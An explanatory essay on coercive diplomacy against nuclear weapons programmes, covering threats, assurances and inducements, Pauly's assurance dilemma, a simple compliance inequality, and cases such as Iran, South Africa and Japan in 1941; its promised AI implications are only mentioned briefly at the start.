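# Combining threats of force with offers and assurances to stop weapons programmes, and what this implies for AI

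## Threats, demands, assurances and inducements

Coercive diplomacy is the use of threats, and sometimes of limited force, to persuade another state to stop or undo something without first defeating it in war. Between 1990 and 2005, Western governments tried it against weapons programmes in Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran. They often combined threats with offers, such as nuclear reactors, an end to sanctions or a promise to leave the government in power. Both the threat and the offer affect whether the target complies, and they can work against each other. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence, because proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

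An exchange between the United States and Iran in March 2025 combined a demand, threats and, apparently, inducements. President Donald Trump wrote to Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, to seek a new deal restraining Iran's nuclear programme, according to Gambrell and Weissert (2025), *Trump says he sent a letter to Iran to open nuclear talks*. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the letter set a two-month deadline. In a telephone interview on 30 March, Trump said, "If they don't make a deal, there will be bombing," and made a lesser threat of tariffs, according to Reuters' *Trump threatens bombing if Iran does not make nuclear deal*. The Times of Israel's *Trump says Iran faces ‘bad, bad things’* relayed a report that the letter also offered to lift sanctions and open the door to cooperation. Iran replied through Oman that it would not negotiate directly while the American "maximum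 pressure" campaign of sanctions continued.

The *demand* is the change that the coercer, the state making the threat, wants from the target, in this case an agreement curbing the nuclear programme. The *threat* is the harm the coercer says it will inflict if the target refuses. The *inducement* is a new benefit offered in return for compliance, such as cooperation between the two countries. The *coercive assurance* is the promise that if Iran makes a deal, the bombing will not come. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, words it as "if you comply, I will not harm you". Trump's sentence about bombing left this assurance out, so Iranian officials had to infer it and judge whether they believed it.

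### A harm withheld and a benefit added

A coercer can offer a target both assurances, such as a promise not to bomb, and inducements, such as a gift of reactors, in return for complying. Only an inducement gives the target something it would not have had if the coercer had never made a demand. A target that complies and merely escapes bombing is worse off than it would have been without the coercer, because it has given up its weapons programme. Pauly cites a comparison from the scholarly literature that likens assurances to contracts and inducements to side payments.

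The two promises can also fail separately. A coercer could deliver the reactor on schedule and bomb the country afterwards, or it could refrain from bombing but never build the reactor. Even a target that is confident of receiving the benefit must therefore still judge whether the coercer will harm it.

Sanctions relief is hard to place on either side of this line, because it is a gain compared with today but only the end of a punishment compared with the time before the sanctions began. Pauly treats it as the end of a punishment when he describes American policy towards North Korea in 2019. Washington would lift some sanctions if Pyongyang gave up its weapons, and would add aid and investment as inducements. He also notes that keeping a promise to lift sanctions may take substantial action, because they are usually already in place. A coercer generally withholds force until it carries out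 the threat, so it may be able to keep a promise not to use force by doing nothing.

### Coercion and brute force

Bombing a weapons programme can be brute force rather than coercion. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguished taking what you want from making someone give it to you. He called the first brute force, which succeeds when it is used and depends only on overcoming the enemy's strength. Coercion relies on the power to hurt, which is most successful when held in reserve, because the victim gives in to avoid further pain.

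The pain therefore has to be avoidable. The target must understand what will bring on the violence and what will prevent it, and must believe that complying will work. Schelling adds that the two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed. If the coercer valued the target's suffering more than any concession the target could make, there would be nothing to bargain over.

An air raid can be either brute force or coercion. Destroying an enrichment plant so that it cannot produce anything is brute force. Destroying one building to show what will happen to the rest unless the government shuts the programme down is coercion. Schelling remarks that the difference lies as often in the intent as in the instrument, which is a problem for the people being bombed because they can see the damage but not the intent. Brute force can accomplish only what needs no collaboration from the other side, so it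 can wreck a plant but cannot make a government hand over its records or let inspectors in.

Practitioners sometimes confuse these terms. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military readers, reports that a draft US joint doctrine publication used "compellence", Schelling's word for one kind of coercion, to mean what he had called brute force. An officer who learned the word that way could plan a campaign of destruction and mistake it for bargaining.

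### Deterrence and compellence

Coercion can aim to keep an adversary from starting something (deterrence) or to make it act, whether by stopping, withdrawing or dismantling (compellence). Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, traces most of the differences to timing and to who must move first. A state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, indefinitely if all goes well, but to compel it must start something that will stop only when the other side gives way. It therefore needs a deadline that leaves enough time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. It also has to specify how much is enough, because "go back", unlike "stop where you are", doesn't make clear how far the adversary must go.

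Deterrence and compellence also differ in their assurances, and the later cases depend on this difference. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes that stopping will prevent the shot. In deterrence, the two sides confirm that promise every day, since the adversary stays back and nobody fires. In compellence, the target has to move back a mile before it can find out whether the coercer will shoot anyway or demand a second mile. Schelling thinks a coercer will find it hard to show in advance that its assurance is good unless it has a long record of keeping its word.

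Deterrence can also fail without assurance. McCallion (2025), in *Grand strategy*, observes that hawks concentrate on capability and resolve and tend to forget assurance, but an adversary who expects to be shot regardless may make a desperate grab for the gun.

"Do not build a bomb" is a deterrent demand on a state that has not built one, while "Dismantle your enrichment plant" is compellent. A government with an enrichment plant and no bomb may well receive both demands from the same coercer in the same week, and they can interfere with each other. Pauly makes the point about North Korea, which already has weapons. Deterrence implies that North Korea will come to no harm unless it attacks, but the demand to disarm or suffer implies that harm may come even if it attacks nobody.

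### Coercive diplomacy in the narrower sense

Alexander George, a political scientist, preferred "coercive diplomacy" to Schelling's "compellence" because "compellence" suggested near-exclusive reliance on threats, when persuasion and compromise might also help. He also wanted to distinguish defensive uses of threats from blackmail. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, by George and Simons, confines coercive diplomacy to defensive efforts to persuade an opponent to stop or reverse an action already under way, and defines blackmail as using threats to extract something of value from a victim. If the coercer uses force at all, it uses just enough to show resolve and make the threat of more force believable.

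Calling a demand "defensive" is a judgement that the target will often dispute. The United States sees its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium as a response to a danger, but Iran can describe the same demand as an attempt to take something from it with threats, which is how George defines blackmail.

George ranks demands by how ambitious they are. The coercer may want the opponent to stop what it is doing, undo what it has done, or change its government, and the last of these pushes the strategy to its limits. Larger demands make the opponent resist more strongly. A policy maker must also decide how much urgency to create, what punishment to threaten and whether to offer inducements. George does not treat reassurance as a separate choice, but mentions it in passing along with inducements.

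*Coercive Diplomacy* (Jakobsen, 2007) lists assurances separately from inducements. It argues that success against a determined opponent requires a credible threat of quick defeat, a deadline, credible assurances against future demands, and inducements. Jakobsen concedes that these requirements conflict, since the coercer must frighten and reassure the same people at the same time. He counts 37 exchanges in Western attempts from 1990 to 2005, of which only five were lasting successes. Nine of the exchanges concerned weapons programmes. Four of these were temporary successes, two were failures, one was a lasting success (Libya in 2003), and two were still running when he wrote.

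Jakobsen's table lists assurances in only three of the nine exchanges, the Libyan success and the two North Korean rounds. Both outright failures, Libya before 1997 and Iraq in 2002–03, included threats of regime change. One scholar's classification of nine exchanges with four governments cannot isolate the effect of the assurances, and Iraq complied temporarily three times when the table lists no assurances. But the pattern at least matches what Schelling's logic would predict.

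### Security assurances and security guarantees

The word "assurance" has several other uses in diplomacy. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, complains that officials and scholars use it and its relatives interchangeably and with different connotations. The main promises are these:

| Term | The promise | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive assurance | If you comply, I will not carry out my threat | The target of that threat |
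| Reassurance | I mean you no harm | An adversary, with no particular threat in play |
| Negative security assurance | I will not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against you | States without nuclear weapons |
| Positive security assurance | I will assist you if someone attacks or threatens you with nuclear weapons | States without nuclear weapons |
| Security guarantee | I will defend you | An ally |

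The most important distinction is between an assurance and a guarantee. In ordinary diplomatic use, a security assurance is a promise to respect the recipient's sovereignty or not to attack it, while a guarantee is a promise to fight on its behalf. A speaker at Brookings (2014) explained that to Americans, "guarantee" means a commitment of military force, like those that NATO members, South Korea and Japan have.

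Ukraine asked for security guarantees when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, recounts that the United States would not promise to send its forces, so Ukraine got assurances instead in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994. Under the wider settlement, Russia also agreed to supply reactor fuel to make up for the uranium in the warheads, which was an inducement in the strict sense.

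### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs either uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction, or plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when the more common uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, estimates that it can no longer rule out a bomb at roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

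Enrichment is the hard step on the uranium route. It raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%. Power reactors mostly run on 3 to 5%, and the 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 3.67%. Weapons designers want about 90%. Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021, far above anything a power reactor needs.

These percentages understate how much of the work of reaching weapons grade has already been done. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. To reach 3.67%, centrifuges must remove about 113 of the other 139 atoms. At 60%, less than one other atom remains for each atom of uranium-235, and going on to 90% removes only about half an atom more. (This calculation ignores the uranium-235 lost in the waste.) Measured by centrifuge work, uranium at 3.67% is already more than halfway to weapons grade, and uranium at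 60% is well over nine-tenths of the way. A cap on enrichment therefore lengthens the time needed to reach weapons grade, and a lower cap lengthens it considerably more.

On the plutonium route, a state irradiates uranium in a reactor, removes the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water to slow their neutrons can run on natural uranium, which a state may be able to mine at home, and an operator who wants good bomb material can remove the fuel early.

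A coercer offering reactors as an inducement would much rather offer light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor, because they are harder to misuse for weapons. They use ordinary water and need enriched fuel, so a country without an enrichment plant must buy fuel from a supplier who can cut it off. The operator has to shut the whole reactor down to change the fuel, which inspectors would almost certainly notice. In normal operation the fuel stays in for years, and its plutonium builds up heavier isotopes that make a weapon harder to design. Misuse is still possible, because the spent fuel contains plutonium that a government could extract if it were willing to shut the reactor down early and reprocess the fuel.

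### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Before any of these crises, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, already offered states civilian nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they keep to the treaty's ban on weapons. It also commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

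Article IV does not mention enrichment. Iran reads the right as covering it, and American governments have long resisted that reading. This disagreement raises the baseline problem again. A coercer that agrees to let a target enrich to 3.67% may see this as a generous inducement, while the target thinks it is only being allowed to do what it already had a right to do.

A coercer that claims *limited aims* says it wants only the stated change, such as the end of one programme, and not the target's defeat or a new government. Trump's letter asked for a nuclear deal, and Khamenei had to consider whether that was all Trump wanted. The bombers that made the threat believable did not help him answer that question. Pauly calls this difficulty the assurance dilemma. Reactors, sanctions relief and cooperation all make compliance more attractive, but when does offering them also make the claim of limited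 aims more believable?

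## Why complying must be safer than defying

A government will give up a weapons programme under threat only if it believes that complying reduces the danger it faces by enough to justify losing the programme. It can accept some remaining danger, because defying the coercer is dangerous too.

A simple inequality expresses this choice. Let *p* be the chance that the coercer punishes the target if it defies, and *q* the chance that the coercer punishes it even if it complies. Let *C* be the cost of the punishment to the target and *V* the value it places on the programme. If the target defies, it keeps the programme but expects to suffer *p* × *C*. If it complies, it loses the programme and still expects to suffer *q* × *C*. It therefore complies if

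(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *V*.

The left side is the harm the target avoids by complying. The table uses invented numbers, with *C* at 100 and *V* at 30.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Harm avoided by complying | Value of the programme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable threat, believable assurance | 0.8 | 0.1 | 70 | 30 | Complies |
| Same threat, doubtful assurance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20 | 30 | Defies |
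| After a military build-up | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 30 | Defies |

When the target doubts the assurance, it defies even a threat that it fully believes. Sending more bombers, as an adviser who looked only at *p* might recommend, can make the threat less effective. Suppose the build-up makes the target almost certain that defiance will bring an attack, but also leads it to think that an attack is probably coming even if it complies. Complying would then spare it only 10 units of harm, half as much as before the build-up.

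A build-up still helps whenever it raises *p* by more than it raises *q*. But *p* cannot go above 1, so with these values of *C* and *V*, a target that puts *q* at 0.7 or higher will defy even a threat it considers certain.

The coercer could instead threaten a more severe punishment. The harm would have to exceed 150 with the doubtful assurance and 300 after the build-up. If *p* and *q* are equal, no punishment is severe enough, because complying does not make the target any less likely to suffer it. Pauly (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *The Art of Coercion*. He argues that targets will accept a larger risk of being punished despite complying to escape a more severe punishment, but will not concede if they think the punishment is coming regardless.

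The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 came close to this limit. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book, Pauly recounts that criminals linked to North Korea encrypted files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for their return. The threat was clearly real, since the hackers had already locked the files, and the price was low. But victims had little reason to think paying would unlock anything, and a week later only about 300 had paid. Some victims presumably had backups, so mistrust may not explain every refusal.

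### How a stronger threat weakens the promise

The usual model of coercion leaves out *q*. The coercer makes a threat, the target defies or concedes, and conceding ends the crisis peacefully. Scholars justified this by pointing out that punishment also hurts the coercer, so a coercer that has got what it wanted has no reason to continue. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), which preceded his book, Pauly adds that the coercer chooses again whether to punish after the target concedes, and that the target considers this choice before conceding.

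The assurance dilemma arises because measures that make a coercer's threat more believable tend to make its promise not to attack if the target complies less believable. Suppose the coercer moves bombers within range of the target. This makes an attack look more likely if the target defies, but the bombers will still be there after the target complies, and a weak target has no good way to punish a strong coercer for breaking its word. The coercer could send the bombers home to reassure the target, but the target might then conclude that the coercer is no longer willing to attack.

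The trade-off is gradual when it comes from military strength, but it can appear suddenly when the coercer gives up control over whether to carry out the threat. A legislature that writes sanctions into law makes them more believable because the president cannot quietly drop them, but the president then cannot reliably promise to lift them. The US Congress put presidents in this position in 2017, when it restricted their power to lift sanctions on Russia for interfering in the 2016 election.

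The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 is a starker example. As Pauly tells it, the local German commander threatened to raze the city unless it surrendered, and ordered preparations for an air raid to make the threat more believable. The city surrendered, and the commander appears to have meant his promise to spare it, but his order to hold off reached the air base late and the bombers dropped sixty tons of ordnance anyway.

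### Why a coercer might punish a target that complied

Some coercers intend to punish the target even if it complies. A government that has already decided on war can use talks to hide its mobilisation or shift the blame, as Japan did in 1941 when its diplomats kept negotiating with the United States after Tokyo had chosen to fight. Others want both the concession and the punishment, because an attack weakens a rival and warns others. Pauly cites Henry Kissinger, who called for air strikes on Cambodia in 1975 even after the United States had secured the release of a captured ship's crew. A target cannot easily tell such coercers from honest ones, since both mobilise forces and make demands.

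A coercer that means what it says may still punish after compliance. It usually wants several things from a rival and often attaches the same punishment to all of them. Pauly calls such demands *entangled*. If the same sanctions punish a government for both its nuclear programme and its human rights record, conceding on the nuclear programme alone may bring no relief. A new dispute can also lead the coercer to withdraw what it gave in return for compliance. In 2023 Iran released five American detainees in exchange for access to $6 billion of its own oil revenue. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, Washington got the money frozen again before Iran had used any of it.

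The coercer may also lose control of its own side. It recruits allies and domestic hawks because their support makes the threat more frightening, but some of them want more from the target than the coercer does. Pauly calls such supporters *spoilers* if they can punish the target themselves and would do so despite a deal. In 1757 the French general Montcalm agreed surrender terms with the British garrison of Fort William Henry and let it leave. His Native allies had canoed hundreds of miles with plunder as their only pay and did not accept that the surrender had ended their claim to it. They attacked the departing columns and inflicted dozens of casualties.

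Conceding may change the coercer's mind, because a government that admits to a secret weapons programme also reveals how much it has been hiding. The coercer may decide that it asked for too little, or that no agreement with such a government is worth having. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls a version of this the "cheater's dilemma", in which admitting to past deception strengthens the suspicion that there is more to find. Even a sincere coercer cannot remove this risk with a promise, because it does not know how it will react to facts it has not yet learned.

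### Pauly's remedies and the South African case

Pauly recommends that coercers attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that a target which concedes on one demand avoids the punishment tied to it. He says they should also show that they control their hawks and allies, whether by buying them off, bringing them into the deal or keeping them out of the talks. Finally, he recommends that coercers tell the target what they already know about its secret activities, so that it can admit to those activities without revealing anything new.

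These steps can also help a target tell whether the coercer is sincere. A government that secretly wants a war has little reason to risk political support by narrowing its demands or restraining an ally who wants the same war. None of the steps requires the coercer to withdraw its bombers, so Pauly thinks coercers can manage the dilemma but not eliminate it.

His chapter on South Africa involves all three remedies. From 1975 the United States and others pressed the apartheid government to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and open all its nuclear sites to inspection. In 1977 foreign governments confronted it with their intelligence findings, and it backed down from a "cold" nuclear test, a test of the device without its nuclear core. But South African leaders were also under pressure to end apartheid, and came to believe that signing the treaty would not spare them from sanctions. The Reagan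 administration tried to separate the two issues in the mid-1980s, until Congress passed broad anti-apartheid sanctions. Pauly rates the threats of that period as believable and painful, but the assurance as weak. South Africa refused to sign and built six bombs.

A drawback of separating demands is that rewarding a concession on one can weaken the pressure behind another. To reward South Africa for a nuclear concession, the United States would have had to ease the pressure on a government that still practised apartheid. Members of Congress who wanted apartheid to end had no reason to accept that, and their concern was legitimate.

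The case also fits the theory imperfectly. South African leaders feared the Soviet Union and the Cuban troops in Angola, so they placed a high value on the bomb whatever they thought of American promises. They dismantled their weapons from 1989, when the Cuban threat was receding and they were preparing for the end of white minority rule. Pauly accepts that their reasons were largely unrelated to assurance. The earlier refusals, for which he can draw on the government's own documents, are better evidence for his theory.

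Narrowing demands may also weaken the threat. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) finds in a formal model that larger demands can make a state look more determined to fight for better terms, provided both sides share the benefits of avoiding conflict. A coercer that drops half its demands to seem less greedy could therefore seem less resolute.

A few threats come with an assurance built in. Pauly describes how Turkey's president threatened in 2016 to put Syrian refugees on buses to Europe unless the European Union provided aid. The aid would house and feed the refugees in Turkey, so paying it would remove much of the reason to send them away. The political scientist Kenneth Oye uses the term "explanation", as opposed to "extortion", for statements of the form "if you do this, I will have no need to do that".

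Dismantling an enrichment plant likewise removes the target of a threat to bomb it, but this reassures a government only if it believes the plant was all the coercer cared about. The same bombers could also reach the presidential palace, so a government that suspects the coercer of wanting to overthrow it will take little comfort from having removed one target.

### The commitment problem and the fear of further demands

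Pauly's theory builds on an older puzzle about war. War harms both sides, so there should usually be some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. One of his answers is the *commitment problem*. No authority can enforce agreements between states, so a deal may fail because one side will later have good reason to break it. Fearon used this to explain preventive war. A declining state might accept a rising state's promise not to exploit its future strength if something could enforce that promise. Without enforcement, the declining state may attack before its rival grows stronger.

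A disarmament deal can create this problem even where neither side was rising or declining. In 1938 Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany, including its border fortifications, which made the next demand harder to resist. A weapons programme may protect its owner in a similar way. A target might put *q* at 0.1 while it keeps the programme and at 0.6 once the programme is gone. The decision to comply depends on the second figure, and with the numbers used earlier, that figure leads the target to defy. The coercer may be sincere when it signs, but the target is worried about what the coercer will want in five years.

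Pauly treats coercive assurance as one type of commitment problem, concerned with whether the coercer will punish the target straight after it concedes. He thinks this usually matters more to targets than what might happen in the long run, since a deal that only postpones the danger can still be worth making. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, instead treat the commitment problem as an especially stark case of a more general problem of assurance. This general problem also arises when the concession does not shift the balance of power at all, because a very strong coercer can still make further demands after the deal, as it could before.

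The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what a coercer should do. Letting the target keep part of the programme may help if it fears losing its protection, but a few remaining centrifuges will make little difference if it fears strength that the coercer already has.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, asked why threats against much weaker states fail so often. He argued that a weak state may refuse a demand to build a reputation for toughness, which could deter the next demand. A coercer that understood this could ask for less or compensate the target for the lost reputation. But military strength makes the coercer's information problems worse, so strong coercers are less likely to choose the right demand or compensation. Cebul and colleagues report that, in later statistical work, Sechser found that targets resist more often when the coercer is nearby, can project power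 over a distance or has attacked them before.

Cebul and colleagues agree that targets fear further demands but doubt that they fight to protect their reputation. Their simpler explanation is that a target that expects intolerable demands whatever it does gains nothing by giving in, so it may as well hold on to what it has. Their argument raises *q* in the inequality, whereas Sechser's raises *V*, because a target that concedes now loses its reputation as well as its programme.

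Pauly reads the outbreak of the Pacific War as a failure of this kind. Japan got about 80% of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies in 1941 to restrain Japanese expansion. Pauly, drawing on the political scientist Dale Copeland, recounts that Japan's negotiators offered significant concessions on 28 August and that President Franklin Roosevelt responded with two new conditions. On 26 November, when another deal seemed close, Roosevelt added ten more demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose war. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion can fully explain why a fanatical and militaristic government started a war it had so little hope of winning.

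### A survey experiment and a formal model

Cebul and colleagues also tested whether people weigh threats and assurances in this way. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If Washington refuses, China will harass American forces in the East China Sea to make them leave the region.

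The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to act against American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely if it agreed. These two judgments correspond closely to *p* and *q*. Respondents also chose how firmly the United States should resist, on a four-point scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

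As the assurance dilemma implies, Chinese superiority made the threat more believable, by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and the assurance less believable, by about 0.18 points. A record of keeping the agreement with Vietnam made the assurance more believable, by 0.34 points, and had no detectable effect on the believability of the threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. A reputation for restraint therefore seems to be one of the few things that can make an assurance more believable without weakening the threat.

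But superiority also made respondents *less* willing to resist overall. It made China's assurance somewhat less believable, but it increased the believability of the threat by about twice as much. Cebul and colleagues note that the median respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so *p* had plenty of room to rise. They suspect that extra power could backfire when the target already believes the threat. This happens after the build-up in the invented numbers above, but the experiment did not test such a case, so it remains a conjecture.

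There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. The respondents were citizens of a superpower thinking about another country's islands, and a weak government deciding whether to give up its own weapons might reason differently. The effects were also modest, with each of the two facts alone explaining less than 2% of the variation in how firmly people wanted to resist. The researchers argue that officials think further ahead than the public and so should be at least as sensitive to assurances. This is plausible, but they did not test it on officials. The experiment does show that ordinary people can distinguish *p* from *q*, and that both affect what they recommend.

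The formal model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) suggests that assurances matter in fewer situations than threats do. In most disputes there is a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat helps a state get a better deal within that range. Assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. In the model, this happens either when the sides place so little value on intermediate outcomes that compromise satisfies neither, or when power is shifting between them.

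This is compatible with Pauly's claim that some assurance is always necessary, because the two claims are about different kinds of assurance. Pauly counts any belief that complying will bring safety, even if the coercer never mentions it, whereas Kydd and McManus model assurances that leaders give in public and would be punished at home for breaking. In an ordinary trade dispute, *q* may already be low enough that no promise is needed. A demand to dismantle a weapons programme is more likely to meet Kydd and McManus's conditions, because it shifts power towards the coercer and half a bomb may be worth little to anyone.

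### Are weak threats the simpler explanation?

Many scholars and officials would say that this argument is overcomplicated. They think coercion usually fails because the target believes the coercer is bluffing or believes it can bear the pain, so the remedy is a stronger threat. Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on who is counting, and that stronger states in general have got what they demanded in only 36% of cases. These figures seem to count against relying on strong threats.

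They don't settle the matter, however, because strength can weaken a threat as well as a promise. Cebul and colleagues describe an argument by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, in her book *Cheap Threats* (2016), that American threats lack credibility because the United States is so powerful. It can carry them out without losing much, so making them is weak evidence of its resolve. A target may reason that a government willing to bomb from a safe distance might not fight on if the bombing failed. Chamberlain and Pauly therefore both expect strong states to be poor coercers, so we can't tell from a low success rate which of them is right.

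Pauly lists four explanations for defiance, and each should leave different evidence. To tell them apart, one has to know what the target's leaders believed when they decided.

| Explanation for defiance | In the inequality | What leaders would tell each other | What should change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak threat | *p* or *C* is too low | The coercer is bluffing, or we can bear it | A stronger threat |
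| Unbelievable assurance | *q* is too high | The coercer will punish us anyway | Narrower demands, or proof that the coercer controls its allies |
| Excessive demand | *V* is too high | Nothing it can do to us is worse than giving this up | A smaller demand |
| Later loss of power or reputation | Conceding raises *q* or *V* | We could live with this demand but not with the next one | Protection that lasts after the deal |

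Leaders' private statements are much better evidence here than their public ones. A government that plans to keep its programme will complain that it cannot trust the coercer, whether or not this is the real obstacle, because the complaint is easy to make and wins sympathy. Pauly therefore relies where he can on archives, recordings and interviews, and compares each government with itself at an earlier date. If it concedes soon after the threat grows, with no change in its view of the promise, the threat probably caused the concession. If it holds out against a threat it believes and concedes once the promise improves, assurance is the better explanation.

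By this test he finds that a lack of assurance was more often the obstacle in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He cites Iraqi officials who told visiting inspectors in 2003, when the invasion force was already in place, that nothing anyone did would stop the war. But his own evidence also shows that Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that the concession was partial and that Iran then tentatively sought an assurance. That may be right, but a coercer could reasonably conclude that fear alone had won a concession. Pauly also relies on his own judgement of whether the target believed the threats and promises in each period, and someone who doubted his theory might judge some of the periods differently.

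In his wider count of coercion against nuclear programmes, Pauly finds concessions in 15 of 21 attempts. The count includes partial and temporary concessions, which helps to explain why the success rate is so much higher than Jakobsen's five lasting successes in 37 exchanges. It also includes South Africa's disarmament, which Pauly attributes mainly to the end of apartheid. He does not offer the success rate as evidence for his theory.

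A target's fear of being punished after complying may be justified even though such punishment is rare. A coercer whose promises nobody believes will rarely win a concession, so it will rarely have a promise to break. The broken promises on record come from coercers whose targets believed them.

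## What an offer adds to a promise not to attack

If a target doubts a coercer's promise not to attack, the coercer can also offer it something, such as fuel, money or a trade agreement. The offer may compensate the target for the risk that the coercer breaks its word, persuade the target that this risk is smaller than it feared, or give the coercer a continuing reason to keep its word. An offer that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another.

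### Paying the target to accept the risk

The simplest effect is compensation. Let *B* be the value of the benefit to the target, and *r* the chance that the coercer delivers it. The target now complies if

(*p* − *q*) × *C* + *r* × *B* > *V*.

In the earlier example of a believable threat and a doubtful assurance, complying spared the target 20 units of harm but meant giving up a programme worth 30. Suppose the coercer now also offers a benefit worth 20. If the target thinks the chance of delivery is 0.9, the offer adds 18, which brings the total gain from complying to 38, and the target complies. If it thinks the chance is 0.4, the offer adds only 8, the total is 28, and it still refuses.

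A target that doubts the assurance will probably doubt the delivery too, because a government that has just been bombed is unlikely to receive the reactor it was promised. If the coercer delivers only when it does not attack, a target that puts the chance of attack at 0.6 cannot put the chance of delivery above 0.4. To put it at 0.9, the target must expect to receive the benefit before any attack. Food or cash could be handed over on the day the target complies, but a power station takes years to build. The coercer could also offer a larger benefit, and at a 0.4 chance of delivery, anything worth more than 25 would be enough.

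Compensation can work even when *p* and *q* are equal and no threat can persuade the target. The target might still give up the programme in exchange for a benefit that it expects to receive and values more than the programme. The threat would contribute nothing to such a deal.

How much an offer is worth depends on what the target expected. Baldwin, in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), defines a reward as an improvement on what the target expected when the other side began trying to influence it. A bonus of $100 is no reward to someone who expected $200. This definition helps classify sanctions relief, which is otherwise hard to label as either an assurance or an inducement. Relief is a reward if the target government expected the sanctions to last, but it adds very little if the government expected them to lapse next month anyway.

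Baldwin uses the same idea to criticise Schelling's account of compellence, in which the coercer often inflicts pain until the target acts. In Baldwin's view, the coercer first lowers the target's expectations by punishing it, and then promises to stop. An offer to stop rocking a boat is attractive only to someone whose boat is already rocking. Expectations also rise once a benefit starts to arrive. After several years of fuel deliveries, the target counts on them, and the coercer can threaten to cut them off.

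In the inequality, 18 units of expected benefit have the same effect as 18 units of avoided harm. Baldwin argues that governments still use promises and threats differently, partly because they have to deliver on a promise when it succeeds but carry out a threat when it fails. A coercer that is unsure how much pressure it needs will therefore tend to exaggerate the threat, which it hopes never to carry out, and trim the offer, which it must deliver if the target complies. Baldwin's argument assumes that the size of a threat or promise does not affect its credibility. The assurance dilemma suggests a further problem when that assumption fails, because the exaggerated threat can make the target doubt the assurance while the trimmed offer compensates it less for that doubt.

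He also suggests that governments relying on threats plan mostly for refusal, since compliance requires no response from them. This may be one reason coercers neglect assurance. If no official is assigned to plan for the target's agreement, nobody will have worked out how to restrain the allies and legislators who want to punish it anyway. Baldwin presents these ideas as hypotheses, drawn from deduction, intuition and other disciplines, and he did not test them.

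### What a target can learn from an offer

Compensation does not by itself reduce the target's fear of attack. An offer can reduce that fear by showing the target that the coercer has limited aims, but only if a coercer that wanted to overthrow the target would not have made the same offer.

Suppose being believed is worth 25 to any coercer, because the target then gives up its programme without a fight. The table compares four offers, again with invented numbers.

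| Cost to a coercer with limited aims | Cost to a coercer with unlimited aims | Who makes the offer | What the target learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | Only the coercer with limited aims | The coercer's aims are limited |
| 2 | 2 | Both | Nothing |
| 10 | 10 | Both | Nothing |
| 40 | 40 | Neither | Nothing, since no offer arrives |

The coercer with limited aims gains 15 by making the first offer, while the coercer with unlimited aims would lose 15 and so does not make it. The second offer is a promise that the coercer can revoke with little loss. Both kinds of coercer gain 23 by making it, so the target has no reason to revise its opinion. The last two rows show that sacrifice alone is not enough, because the offer must require a larger sacrifice from the coercer with unlimited aims than from the one with limited aims.

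An offer might make a promise not to attack more credible if it made a later attack harder for the coercer or more damaging to it. Helping the target improve its air defences would be an extreme example. If the coercer's own companies built factories in the target's territory and sent staff to run them, an attack would endanger the coercer's own people and property. Formally recognising the target's government could make it harder for the coercer to recruit allies for a war to remove that government. Cash is a weaker signal, unless the target can spend it on its defence.

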